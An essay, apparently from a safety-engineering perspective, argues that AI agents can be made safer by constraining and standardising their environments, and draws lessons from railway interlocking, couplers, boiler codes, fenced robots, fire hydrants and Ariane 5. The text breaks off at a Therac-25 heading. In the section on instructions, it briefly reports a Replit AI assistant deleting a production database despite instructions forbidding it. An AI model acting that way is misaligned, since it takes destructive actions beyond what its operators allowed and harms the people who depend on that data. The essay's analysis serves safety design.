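# Standardising the environments of autonomous AI agents as a safety strategy

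## What does it mean to standardise an agent's environment?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through tools or machines. For example, if a user asks for a flight from Montreal to Boston, a chatbot suggests some options, while an agent books the seat and emails the details. The agent's environment is everything it can observe or change, including files, websites, software services, devices and people.

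Developers can try to make an AI agent safer by changing the agent itself, for example by training it differently or giving it clearer instructions. They can also leave the agent as it is and change its environment. They might limit the requests it can send, restrict the files it can reach, or give every website it visits the same machine-readable layout. Engineers used this approach with machinery long before AI agents existed. It appeals today partly because nobody can reliably predict what a large language model will do next by examining its internals, whereas an interface is ordinary software that people can inspect.

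Advocates of this approach claim that the right environment limits the harm an agent can do and that it makes the agent's behaviour predictable. Evidence for one claim often does not support the other.

### What an agent can see and do

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses websites as a loop. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o_t*, such as a screenshot, and picks an action *a_t* from its action space *A*, which for a browser agent contains clicking, typing, opening addresses and managing tabs. It chooses using a policy, π(*a_t* | *i*, *o_t*, history), which assigns a probability to each available action given the user's instruction *i*, the current observation and the history so far. The action changes the state of the environment, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats.

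The policy is part of the agent, while the observations, the contents of *A* and the effects of each action are part of the environment, and whoever runs the environment can alter them. Removing an action from *A* prevents its effect under any policy, as long as no combination of the remaining actions has the same effect. For example, an agent that has no delete command but can run its own scripts can still delete whatever those scripts can reach.

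An agent with only a few actions can still have large effects. *Building the Web for Agents* (2025) describes AppAgent, which operates a phone using only a handful of actions (tap, long-press, swipe, text, back, exit). A few taps in a banking app can move a lot of money. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by their causal impact rather than by how many actions they have. Its scale runs from agents that only observe, through agents whose actions are few or have limited effects, to agents that can reshape their environment across many dimensions. The same model can sit at different points on that scale depending on its tools. *Lifeworld Analysis* similarly observes that any two agents with different senses and available actions inhabit different task environments, even in identical physical surroundings.

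Application programming interfaces (APIs), protocols and sandboxes largely shape an agent's surroundings. An API is a defined set of requests that one program can make of another, and an endpoint is the address where the API accepts one kind of request. A protocol is a set of shared rules for the form and order of messages between systems. A sandbox is an isolated place to run software, with restricted access to files, networks and other programs.

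### Adapting the machine or adapting the world

Designers who want a machine to work in a complex and changing environment can build in adaptive mechanisms, so that it responds flexibly to whatever comes up, or they can simplify and stabilise its surroundings. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described this choice in 1960, when he was asked to answer the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" He wrote, "We can adapt organism to environment or environment to organism." *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) discusses Simon's answer and gives the example of crossing a continent, which explorers did on foot and railway companies did by laying track.

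Langlois points out that a system which gains speed by eliminating variation from its surroundings becomes vulnerable to whatever variation remains. Organisations cope by placing people between the disorder outside and the routine inside. Langlois, following Arthur Stinchcombe, calls these people buffers. A physician turns symptoms and test results into a diagnosis that gives nurses and pharmacists clear instructions, and a professor turns an essay into a letter grade that the registrar's office can process. Language-model agents fit oddly into this scheme because companies often want them to act as buffers. An agent that handles complaints reads whatever customers write and converts it into a request that the company's software accepts. The customers' messages remain as messy as before, so the company can simplify only the agent's output.

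Simon later gave a reason to think that surroundings shape behaviour as well as limit it. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes an ant taking an irregular path across a beach and attributes the path's complexity to the beach's surface rather than to the ant. By that reasoning, the ant should walk straight across a flat beach. But the argument works only if the creature is simple, and Simon kept human beings simple only by counting their stored memories as part of the environment they adapt to. If what a language model absorbed in training also counts as part of its environment, then a large part of that environment is inside the model, where no interface can simplify it.

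David Autor, an economist at MIT, reached the same choice by studying employment. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014) starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell. If people cannot state the rules of a task, programmers cannot write them down. One way around the problem is machine learning, which infers the rules from examples. The other is what Autor calls environmental control, in which engineers simplify the setting until the machine no longer needs the missing rules. For example, car plants use robots to install windshields on the assembly line, where every car arrives in the same condition. Repair firms send technicians, because removing a broken windshield and preparing the old frame requires adjustments that no robot could make at the time.

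Autor's less obvious case is the Google self-driving car of that period. It compared its sensor readings with hand-curated maps and signalled for its human operator to take over when the road differed from the map's fixed features, as at an unexpected detour. Autor likened it to a train on invisible tracks. But the car also braked and steered around obstacles in real time, so the two methods overlapped even here. They overlap much more in current agents, which developers build with machine learning and then place in controlled settings. Autor was also concerned with whether a machine could do a job at all, which is a separate question from whether it could do the job without causing harm.

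The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave the idea a more general name. In robotics an envelope is the three-dimensional space that a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extends the word to the surroundings that people build around machines of limited ability. A dishwasher is a robot that comes with its envelope, a closed box in which a simple mechanism is enough. Floridi holds that people have been enveloping the wider world in the same way for decades, and that driverless vehicles were getting about more easily because their surroundings increasingly suited them, not because the machines had become intelligent. (He also warned that people might end up adjusting to the machines.)

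Enveloping in this sense makes machines effective, but an effective machine may still be dangerous. In *Enveloping the World*, Floridi lists financial markets among the highly enveloped environments, because the relevant data are machine-readable and programs may decide and act in fractions of a second. He mentions them as places where some pressing problems arise.

### Robbins's five requirements

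Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, turns Floridi's account of when machines succeed into a test of when people should accept them. Robbins argues that an opaque machine-learning system is acceptable if it operates inside an envelope, a small physical or virtual environment that lets it do its job while preventing harm. This answers the many people who had asked that such systems explain their decisions, since some are useful precisely because they do not work by reasons a person could state. A dishwasher's envelope avoids problems that a humanoid robot at the sink would face. The robot might scour a nonstick pan or mistake a tablet computer for a plate and wash it, and the instruction "wash the dishes" does not tell it where the job ends.

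To draw such an envelope, Robbins argues, people must first know five things about a machine:

- its training data, because a skin-cancer detector that learned mostly from fair-skinned patients does poorly on darker skin;
- its boundaries, meaning the situations it can encounter, which for a robot vacuum cleaner are one floor of a home;
- its inputs, meaning the combined data from all its sensors and feeds;
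- its function, meaning what it is for;
- its outputs, meaning everything it can do, so that a driverless car has one function, to get from A to B, but every turn and swerve is an output.

The requirements trade off against one another. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, can only output a legal move. Robbins remarks that even if someone fed it live security-camera footage from all over the world, it would produce nothing worse than a move in Go. When people cannot list a system's inputs in advance, its possible outputs must be harmless whatever the input.

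Robbins also discusses a program that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the voice pattern suggests cardiac arrest. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily. Robbins argues that a missed arrest leaves the caller no worse off than without the program. But the caller could be worse off if an operator who has come to trust the program takes the absence of an alert as reassurance. Even though the program's output is only a yes or no, the harm still depends on how the operator responds to it.

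Robbins concedes that an enveloped machine may be very bad at its function. The larger difficulty for agents is that the five requirements explicitly exclude general AI, a machine that accepts unlimited inputs and performs many different tasks. In 2019 Robbins set that case aside as not even on the horizon. Today's language-model agents take open-ended instructions and act through whatever tools someone connects to them, so they are already hard to fit to the requirements on inputs and function. A 2017 OECD text, reproduced in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), described AI systems as having architectures that limit them to the actions that make sense for a given application. Someone has to add that limit to a general-purpose agent afterwards, and the most promising way is to restrict its outputs.

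### Constraint without standardisation, and the reverse

A constraint removes possible actions or states from an environment. Standardisation makes environments alike in specified respects, so that what holds in one holds in the others. Factory-made dishwashers are both constrained and standardised, which may be why the two ideas are easily confused, but either can exist without the other.

Suppose a programmer sets up a sandbox for one afternoon's work, with no network connection and a copy of a single folder. This constrains the agent tightly but does not standardise its environment. A colleague's sandbox may have different files and tools and a working network connection, so testing an agent in one gives little evidence of how it would behave in the other.

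The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the opposite case. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has become the usual way to connect AI models to business tools and data. It standardises the form of those connections, but a correctly formed message can still contain a seriously harmful request. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification lists security principles, such as user approval for certain requests, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and leaves consent and access controls to the people who build with it. The July 2026 version went further. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

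Standardising an agent's environment has safety value even when it doesn't restrict what the agent can do. Agents can fail when a database returns its columns in a new order, when dates change format or when someone renames an API parameter, and a standard that keeps these details constant removes that source of failure. A standard also lets companies share evidence that their agents are reliable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated set of operating conditions and documented evidence, and that the evidence holds only while those conditions stay materially the same. Companies that each connect their agents differently would therefore each need their own evidence.

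Some proposals aim for both. Lù and colleagues want websites to offer an "Agentic Web Interface" for agents. Its standard set of actions might be wider than today's web APIs allow but narrower than what a human visitor can do. The proposal applies Simon's idea of adapting the environment to the organism. They deliberately offer no prototype, so the interface remains a design goal.

An instruction is neither a constraint nor a standard, because it leaves the agent's action space unchanged. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

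### Three senses of "predictable"

An online shop could give the agent that handles its refunds full access to its database. The agent could then pay any sum to anyone, alter orders or erase customer records. Or the shop could let the agent move money only through an endpoint that allows at most $50 per refund and 20 refunds an hour. The shop could then lose at most $1,000 an hour in refunds, whatever the agent does, even if someone has tricked it.

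This is predictability in the sense of bounded outcomes, meaning that the result stays within known limits whatever the agent does. The bound holds only if the agent can reach the money solely through the endpoint and the limit applies to the shop as a whole. Ten copies of the agent with separate quotas could lose $10,000 an hour. Because the limit is hourly, a fault that nobody notices for a day can cost $24,000. The limit also covers only refunds paid, so it does not stop an agent from turning away every honest customer.

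The cap also doesn't make the agent's decisions correct, and all 20 refunds it issues in an hour may be wrong. The agent might also approve a claim in the morning and reject the same claim in the afternoon. It would then lack consistent behaviour, which means doing much the same when a task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues score one part of this, consistency of outcome, by running each task several times, finding the share *p* of successful runs and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. If the agent judges a claim correctly in five runs out of ten, that claim scores 0. It scores 1 if all ten judgements are correct, but also if all ten are wrong, so a perfect score doesn't show that the agent judges claims correctly.

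The shop might settle for foreseeable failure, where staff can say in advance when and how the agent will go wrong. If they knew that it mishandled partial deliveries, they could take those claims themselves. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" for something close to this, and measure it by whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. When such an agent is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. They treat bounded severity separately, under "safety".

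The three properties also differ in whether they need retesting when the agent changes. Pan and colleagues want documentation and new tests of the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid. If the shop switches to a new model, the $1,000 limit still holds without new tests. The consistency score and the list of known weak spots describe the old model, so staff would have to redo both.

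## How did standardised surroundings make machines reliable?

The engineers who made earlier machines dependable standardised different things in different industries. Gunmakers standardised the dimensions of each part, and railway signal engineers limited which combinations of track and signal settings could occur. Brake designers determined what a train would do when something broke. Boiler engineers specified how strong the shell had to be and who checked it. Several of these industries became much safer, but over the same decades steel improved and new laws made accidents expensive for employers, so standards may deserve less credit than they usually get.

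### Interchangeable parts

In an eighteenth-century gun shop, a craftsman filed each part until it fitted its neighbours. A part from one musket usually did not fit another, so every repair also needed a craftsman. Northeastern University's *Interchangeable Parts* defines interchangeable parts as parts made to such close tolerances that people can assemble them without alteration. A tolerance is the amount by which a part may differ from its stated size.

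Suppose a drawing calls for holes between 10.00 and 10.05 mm across and pins between 9.90 and 9.95 mm. The tightest possible pair leaves a gap of 0.05 mm and the loosest leaves 0.15 mm. If the mechanism works at both extremes, it works with any pin in any hole, and nobody has to test each pair. Inspectors enforced such limits with gauges, hard metal patterns that a part must fit. They compared every part with the same pattern rather than with another part, so small errors did not build up from one part to the next. Google Arts & Culture shows a set that belonged to Major William Thornton, a US Army inspector, for checking each part of the Model 1841 rifle.

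The Army had a practical reason to pay for interchangeable parts. According to Financial History (2023), its Ordnance Department learned during the War of 1812 that the armouries spent more time repairing badly made weapons than making new ones. In 1813 the War Department ordered 20,000 pistols from the gunmaker Simeon North and required interchangeable parts. North seems to have made only a few hundred before the department changed the specification. John Hall got further with rifles at the Harpers Ferry armoury, where Digital History dates the first interchangeable mass production to 1823. Hall blamed handwork for the variation between parts and wanted machines to do the cutting. But no such machines existed, and Hall, who was nearly bankrupt, needed a large government contract to design them, according to Assembly's *Interchangeable Parts and Concurrent Design*.

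Accounts differ on when manufacturers achieved interchangeable parts. Digital History lists revolvers among the products that factories assembled from such parts by the late 1850s. Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, holds that by 1860 Americans had achieved interchangeability in military rifles and muskets, which tolerate a looser fit, but were far from achieving it in handguns. Langlois dates genuine standardisation of parts to the early twentieth century, shortly before Henry Ford's engineers introduced the moving assembly line in 1913. These accounts probably disagree because they differ on how much hand filing a part can need and still count as interchangeable.

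Whichever of these dates is right, the standard was easier to write than to meet. The War Department wrote interchangeability into a contract in 1813, but manufacturers needed decades of improvements in machine tools, and a buyer willing to pay for the tools, before they could deliver it. The tools were eventually exported. Invention & Technology reports that the British government ordered 152 metalworking machines for its Enfield armoury after American rifles impressed visitors to the London exhibition of 1851.

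Interchangeable parts made guns more consistent and easier to repair, but did not limit the harm a gun could do. Gauges also only check whether a part matches its drawing, so if the drawing contains a mistake, the factory will reproduce it in every copy.

### Signals and blocks on the railways

Points are the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. In the early 1840s a British signalman at a junction set the points by hand and then displayed a signal to the driver. Nothing prevented him from setting the points for one line and the signal for another. Railway companies first gathered the levers into one cabin, which made such mistakes rarer. By about 1856 they had a workable mechanism for linking the levers, called interlocking. Pulling one lever moved sliding bars beneath the lever frame, and these bars locked every lever that would conflict with it. The signalman could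 not clear a signal until he had set the points to match, and he could not move those points while the signal stayed clear.

Interlocking restricted the levers at a railway junction to permitted combinations. Where a double-track branch joined a double-track main line, a signalman worked two point levers and four signal levers. Each lever had two positions, so there were 64 possible combinations, of which only 13 were safe. Cannon Street station in London had nearly seventy levers and millions of possible combinations, of which the interlocking frame allowed 808. The station handled 652 trains on one day around 1870.

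The frame limited the possible outcomes even though its operator was a person, and people are not simple or predictable. It gave the same protection when the signalman was tired, inexperienced or even malicious, because he could only pull levers and the engineers knew exactly what each lever did.

Engineers had to think of every dangerous sequence, and they missed one in the early frames. Captain Tyler, who headed the government's railway inspectors at the Board of Trade, described it in his report on the accidents of 1870. A signalman could clear his signal, let the train approach, put the signal back to danger and then move the points in front of the train or underneath it, and one signalman had done so. Engineers responded with a mechanism that held the points still while a train passed over them.

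American railroads of the same period often relied on an instruction instead. Where two lines crossed on the level, state law or company rules generally required every driver to stop first. The railroads still reported 104 collisions at these crossings between 1873 and 1878. Britain, which protected its crossings with interlocking, had nine such accidents in the nine years to 1878. The United States may have had many more crossings, so the gap probably exaggerates the benefit of interlocking, but it is hard to explain the whole gap that way.

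Interlocking keeps trains apart at a junction. Along the open line, companies at first spaced trains by time, letting a second train leave a set number of minutes after the first. This gave no protection if the first train broke down. Block working spaces trains by distance instead. The company divides the line into sections, and signalmen admit one train to a section at a time, telegraphing each other to confirm that the previous train has left.

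On 12 June 1889 a crowded excursion train stalled on a steep bank near Armagh, in the north of Ireland. The crew divided it to take the front portion ahead. The rear portion had no automatic brake, so it ran back down the hill and hit the train behind. *Details of the Railway Fatal Accident* gives 78 dead, 22 of them schoolchildren, while other accounts give 80. The line had opened in 1864, before new lines were required to use block working. The company had never introduced it there, according to the official report, which Sinton Family Trees reproduces.

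A month later, according to Hansard, the responsible minister confirmed to Parliament that the company used block working on only 23 of its 518 miles and owned no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board of Trade's requirements. He added that the Board could recommend but not enforce the use of a brake vehicle at the tail of every train. Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* on 30 August, eleven weeks after the accident. Under the Act, as published in the Irish Statute Book, the Board could order any company to adopt block working, interlocking and continuous brakes on passenger trains. The brake had to apply itself "in the event of any failure in the continuity of its action", so that a train that came apart would stop.

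McNally's *A runaway disaster* quotes the *Oxford Companion to British Railway History* as saying that serious incidents caused by inadequate braking ceased once the companies had complied. This is a historian's judgement, given without figures, but better technology is unlikely to explain the change, because block working, interlocking and automatic brakes were all available years before 1889. In the summer of that year it became possible to order the companies to use them.

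Driverless metros developed from this system in stages. The track circuit, an American invention of the 1870s, sends an electric current through the rails to hold a relay closed. A train's wheels short-circuit the current, the relay opens and the signal behind the train changes to stop. A flat battery or a broken wire has the same effect, so most faults stop trains rather than letting them collide. Engineers later added devices that brake a train when its driver passes a red signal. On London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, trains drove themselves between stations while an operator closed the doors and pressed the start buttons. The metro in Lille, in northern France, ran without drivers from 1983, and doors along its platforms kept passengers off the track.

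By then there was little left to automate. Rails had always steered the trains, the block system kept them apart, and a closed track had no cross traffic, so the computer only had to control speed, stopping and doors. Cheap, reliable electronics also mattered, but similar electronics did not make cars driverless in 1983.

### Couplers and brakes

American freight railroads were unusually dangerous for the people who worked on them. Workers stepped between moving cars to couple them, and rode on top of the cars to turn the brakes by hand. Coupling cars killed about 300 railroad employees and injured 6,800 in 1889.

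Two inventions removed the need for this. Ely Janney's coupler locks when two cars bump together. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains that George Westinghouse's automatic air brake uses compressed air to hold the brakes off, so a loss of pressure applies them. If a hose bursts or the train separates, the cars stop.

In March 1893 Congress made automatic couplers and power brakes compulsory through the Safety Appliance Act, whose full title is *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*. The Act did not name any inventor's design. From January 1898, every car in interstate traffic needed couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train needed enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen. The Act also called for a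 standard height for drawbars, the bars that carry the couplers, because two automatic couplers at different heights may not meet. The resulting rule for standard-gauge freight cars, recorded in a court decision on Justia, allowed between 31½ and 34½ inches above the rail, which anyone could check with a ruler.

Congress pressed railroads to comply in three ways. A railroad owed $100 for each violation. A railroad that had fitted its own cars with power brakes could refuse other lines' cars that lacked them, so a company that held out risked losing traffic. If the car or train that injured a worker did not meet the law's requirements, the worker no longer lost a claim for having knowingly accepted the risk.

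Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates we can use to check what happened. The row below for other American causes is the total minus the coupling and braking deaths.

| Deaths per thousand trainmen per year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, coupling | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| US, braking | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| US, other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
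| US, all causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| Britain, coupling | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Britain, all causes | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |

Between 1889 and 1901 the death rate from coupling fell by 55% and the death rate from braking fell by 38%, while deaths from all other causes rose by 28%. This strongly suggests that the equipment was responsible for the improvement, because better training, more careful workers or a general change of attitude among managers should have reduced the other deaths too.

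The Act's contribution is less clear. More than half of the fall in coupling deaths had happened by 1895, nearly three years before the equipment became compulsory. Aldrich notes that the railroads began installing it after 1888 because it made them more productive as well as safer. The depression that began in 1893 may also have reduced deaths by reducing traffic. But when the Act passed, only about a quarter of railroad equipment had automatic couplers, and coupling injuries had grown to about 11,300 a year. Most likely, the companies would have converted eventually and the Act made the slower ones convert sooner. British figures also give reason to be cautious about how much the coupler itself achieved. In 1901, British shunters still joined freight wagons by hand, lifting chains with a long pole, yet they died in coupling accidents at almost the same rate as the Americans.

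Standards had little to do with the next improvement in safety. After 1900 the unions won many more rules about locomotives and cars, but Aldrich judges their combined effect small, because they dealt with minor risks. He gives more weight to a federal liability law of 1908, which raised what a worker's death cost the railroad from perhaps $200 to about $2,000, and to the state workers' compensation laws that followed. Large companies then set up safety departments, guarded their machines and required hard hats. Lower staff turnover also meant fewer beginners, who were the most likely to get hurt. Railroad workers' death rates fell steadily after 1910. Standard couplers and brakes had dealt with two well-understood dangers, and the higher cost of accidents gave employers a reason to look for others.

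### Steam boilers

A boiler bursts when steam pressure exceeds what its shell can hold. Engineers can calculate the limit for a cylindrical shell fairly simply, and boiler rules have long used a formula of this kind:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

P is the highest permitted pressure, S the strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R the radius of the boiler and F a safety factor. For steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a half-inch plate, a seam 80% as strong as the plate, a radius of 30 inches and a safety factor of 5, P is about 147 pounds per square inch. The shell should hold five times that pressure, which leaves a margin for corrosion and poor workmanship.

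For most of the nineteenth century American owners faced few such rules. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people. Owners were also raising the pressure, typically from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Inspectors had examined its interior about a year before and its exterior a month before, according to the New England Historical Society, and a label on the outside certified the strength of the steel. But inspectors can miss a hidden crack, and a boiler made of strong plate can still have weak seams.

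ASME conceived its boiler code in 1911 and published the first edition in 1915. The code specified how to build a boiler, but ASME, a private society, could not compel anyone to follow it, and states had their own rules. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* quotes an official who had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps to satisfy different jurisdictions. In 1919 a group of chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors to enforce one code with inspectors who all met the same qualifications. The states still took most of a century to adopt the code. South Carolina's boiler law dates from about 2005, judging by a National Board bulletin, and in 2009 the chairman of the US Chemical Safety Board was still urging more states to adopt the code for pressure vessels (Snow, 2009, *CSB chairman wants more states to adopt ASME pressure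 vessel code*).

The code may not be the only reason explosions became rare, though engineers commonly credit it. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, attributes the reliability of modern pressure vessels to codes and standards in the United States and abroad. But in Britain, deaths from explosions fell without compulsory inspection of factory boilers. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, counts 710 deaths in the 1860s, or 71 a year. From 1878 to 1885 the average was about 41 a year, although the use of steam power had grown enormously.

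Bartrip finds the decline hard to explain and lists several possible causes. Makers began replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel in 1865 and switched to drilled holes and machine riveting in the 1870s. Managers and workers may have become more careful, and better medical care may have saved some of the injured. An 1880 law made employers liable for more accidents, though deaths were already falling by then. Private inspection may also have contributed, but in 1870 it covered fewer than a fifth of the country's boilers, and the owners who paid for it were probably the careful ones. Inspectors who found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew its insurance, and some owners went on using the boiler.

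Inspection was still useful. Fitch reports in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* that American insurance inspectors found about 1.69 million defects in the ten years to 1915 and classed more than a tenth of them as dangerous. Federal rules on the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers took effect a few years before Fitch wrote, and Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions in the latest year or two of statistics. But Fitch worked in insurance, and two years is a short period to judge by. A better test of the ASME code would compare explosions in states that adopted it early and late, allowing for the age and steel of their boilers. Without that comparison, it seems safest to say that the code spread and maintained good practice, while better steel accounted for a large part of the fall in explosions.

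### Robots behind fences

The first robot in a car plant, installed in 1961, lifted hot parts out of a die-casting machine. Early industrial robots could not detect a person in their way, so factories put them in fenced cells. In a typical cell, opening the gate trips a switch that cuts power to the robot's motors. Like interlocking at a junction, this allows either the robot to move or a person to be inside, but not both.

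The fence also makes the robot's task easier, because it keeps people from moving the parts. The same fence provided both reliability and safety, which is perhaps why people tend to treat them as one thing.

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in federal records of workplace deaths. The count stayed between seven and nine per five-year period, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot therefore probably fell, although the installation figures are not specific to the United States and nobody knows how many hours workers spent near the machines.

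At least 24 of the 41 people died while someone was doing maintenance on the robot, and where the records describe the work, it was mostly clearing jams, cleaning sensors or looking for faults. These jobs require a person to go inside the fence. In a 1984 case that federal investigators examined, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting it down, and the arm struck him. The remedy is lockout, a procedure in which workers cut the power and lock the switch before they go in. But this means that during repairs, safety depends on people following a procedure rather than on the fence.

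Less serious accidents also still happen. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022 and classed 54 of them as involving stationary robots. Many of the injuries were finger amputations.

### What the successes had in common

In every case, the machine's relevant behaviour was simple. A locomotive can only follow its track, a boiler's stress follows from its pressure and dimensions, and a welding robot repeats a programmed path. Engineers could therefore work out beforehand what the machine would do in its new surroundings. The signalman is the exception. His behaviour was as varied as anyone's, but he acted on the trains only through a few dozen levers with known effects, which shows that limited controls can substitute for simple behaviour. The lever frame would have guaranteed nothing if he had also been able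 to move the rails by hand.

The standards were also measurable. An inspector could put a gauge on a rifle part, hold a ruler to a drawbar or test whether a brake came on when the hose separated. An instruction such as "drive carefully" would not have counted as a standard, because an inspector could not measure it. For requirements about faults, engineers could specify a safe state for the machine to fall back to, which for a train or a robot was usually standing still. Stopping is not always an option, however, since an aircraft cannot stop in the air and a chemical reaction cannot always be stopped on command.

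Someone also had to make reluctant companies comply, because equipment that joins machines together works only when nearly everyone has it. American railroads had already accepted this about their track, and most settled on a uniform gauge in 1886. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* credits that change with turning hundreds of incompatible lines into a national network. Safety equipment was harder to standardise, because the company paid for it and its workers got much of the benefit. The Midland Railway formally protested in 1866 against having to install interlocking on its new lines. Governments overcame such resistance with fines, liability law, and the power to close a line or refuse to open it. In the United States, they also relied on the threat that neighbouring railroads would turn away a company's cars.

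Finally, the standards improved because people investigated accidents and published what they found. Tyler's reports led to better locks on points, and the first national accident statistics, in 1889, helped persuade Congress to act on couplers. Britain's Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required no inspections, but it let the Board of Trade investigate any explosion it covered, and from 1884 the Board published the results every year. However, companies did not always adopt known remedies. In 1877 the Board told the railway companies that there was no reason for further delay over continuous brakes. Hansard records that, six days after Armagh, an MP reminded the Commons that the Board's inspectors had kept recommending automatic brakes in their reports on many hundreds of accidents since 1877.

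## Where did standardisation fail, and why?

American cities were slow to standardise fire hydrants, as railway companies had been with brakes, and for most of a century the hydrant standard failed mainly because few cities adopted it. Other failures involved standard parts or systems that were already in use. Engineers used them in unsuitable conditions, removed their backups, or relied on a sensor that had stopped working. A few standards were adopted so widely that almost everyone depended on one component, which then failed everywhere at once.

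### Hydrants that did not fit the hoses

On 7 February 1904 a fire started in a basement in Baltimore's business district. Fire crews from Washington arrived by train within a few hours, but could not connect their hoses to Baltimore's hydrants. More crews came from Philadelphia, New York and other cities, but only some of their hoses fitted. The fire burned for thirty hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Seck and Evans (2004), in *Major U.S. Cities Using National Standard Fire Hydrants*, explain that each manufacturer patented its own diameters and screw threads, partly to keep out competitors. The country had about 600 variations of hose coupling. Later in 1904, staff at the National Bureau of Standards tried to put out a small fire and found that hoses from two of the bureau's buildings would not join.

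The danger predated the Baltimore fire. A circular from NIST, as the bureau is now called, also cites the Boston fire of 1872 in its case for uniform couplings. In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association set a standard, with 2½-inch outlets for hoses and 4½-inch outlets for pumping engines, each with a fixed number of threads per inch. Insurers, fire chiefs and waterworks engineers endorsed it, and anyone could check a hydrant with a gauge. But by 1914 only 287 of the country's 8,000 cities and towns complied. Of these cities and towns, 897 had agreed to adopt the standard by 1917, but only 390 were using it.

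Some cities changed their hydrants only after a major fire of their own. Oakland's hydrants still had 3-inch outlets in October 1991, when a fire in the city's hills killed 25 people and engines with standard couplings could not connect to them. The city then replaced every hydrant. In 2004 Seck and Evans found fully standard hydrants in only 18 of the 48 largest American cities.

Standard hydrants might not have saved most of the buildings. Strong, dry winds drove the Oakland fire, and the couplings were one of many problems there. Adaptors also make the cities' reluctance look less foolish. About 40 of the 48 cities had standard outlets for hoses, if not for pumping engines, and crews carry adaptors for the hydrants they expect to meet. Maryland crews near the District of Columbia still need them for Washington's 4-inch pumper outlets. An adaptor is much cheaper than replacing a city's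 hydrants, but it helps only crews that know in advance where they will be working. The largest fires draw crews from far away, who are the least likely to have the right adaptor.

### Ariane 5 and the reused software

Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had taken the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement, almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it worked well. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single number in that system.

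Before launch, an alignment program works out which way is down and which way is north while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, engineers let the program run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart the countdown without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it "for commonality reasons", presumably because they did not want to alter software that worked.

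The program calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow when converted, and protected four. To limit the computer's workload, they left the other three unprotected, including horizontal bias, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

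About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value exceeded the limit. The specification required the computer to shut down after any error so that a backup unit could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The main unit then sent diagnostic data, and the flight computer processed this data as if it described the rocket's movement. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, began to break apart in the airflow and destroyed itself.

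The software behaved consistently, since both units did the same thing for the same reason. But the engineers had moved it outside its envelope, the conditions it was designed for. The companies had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the system on that trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its limits. Ariane 5's engineers could have compared such a declaration with their flight plan.

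### Therac-25 and the missing interlocks

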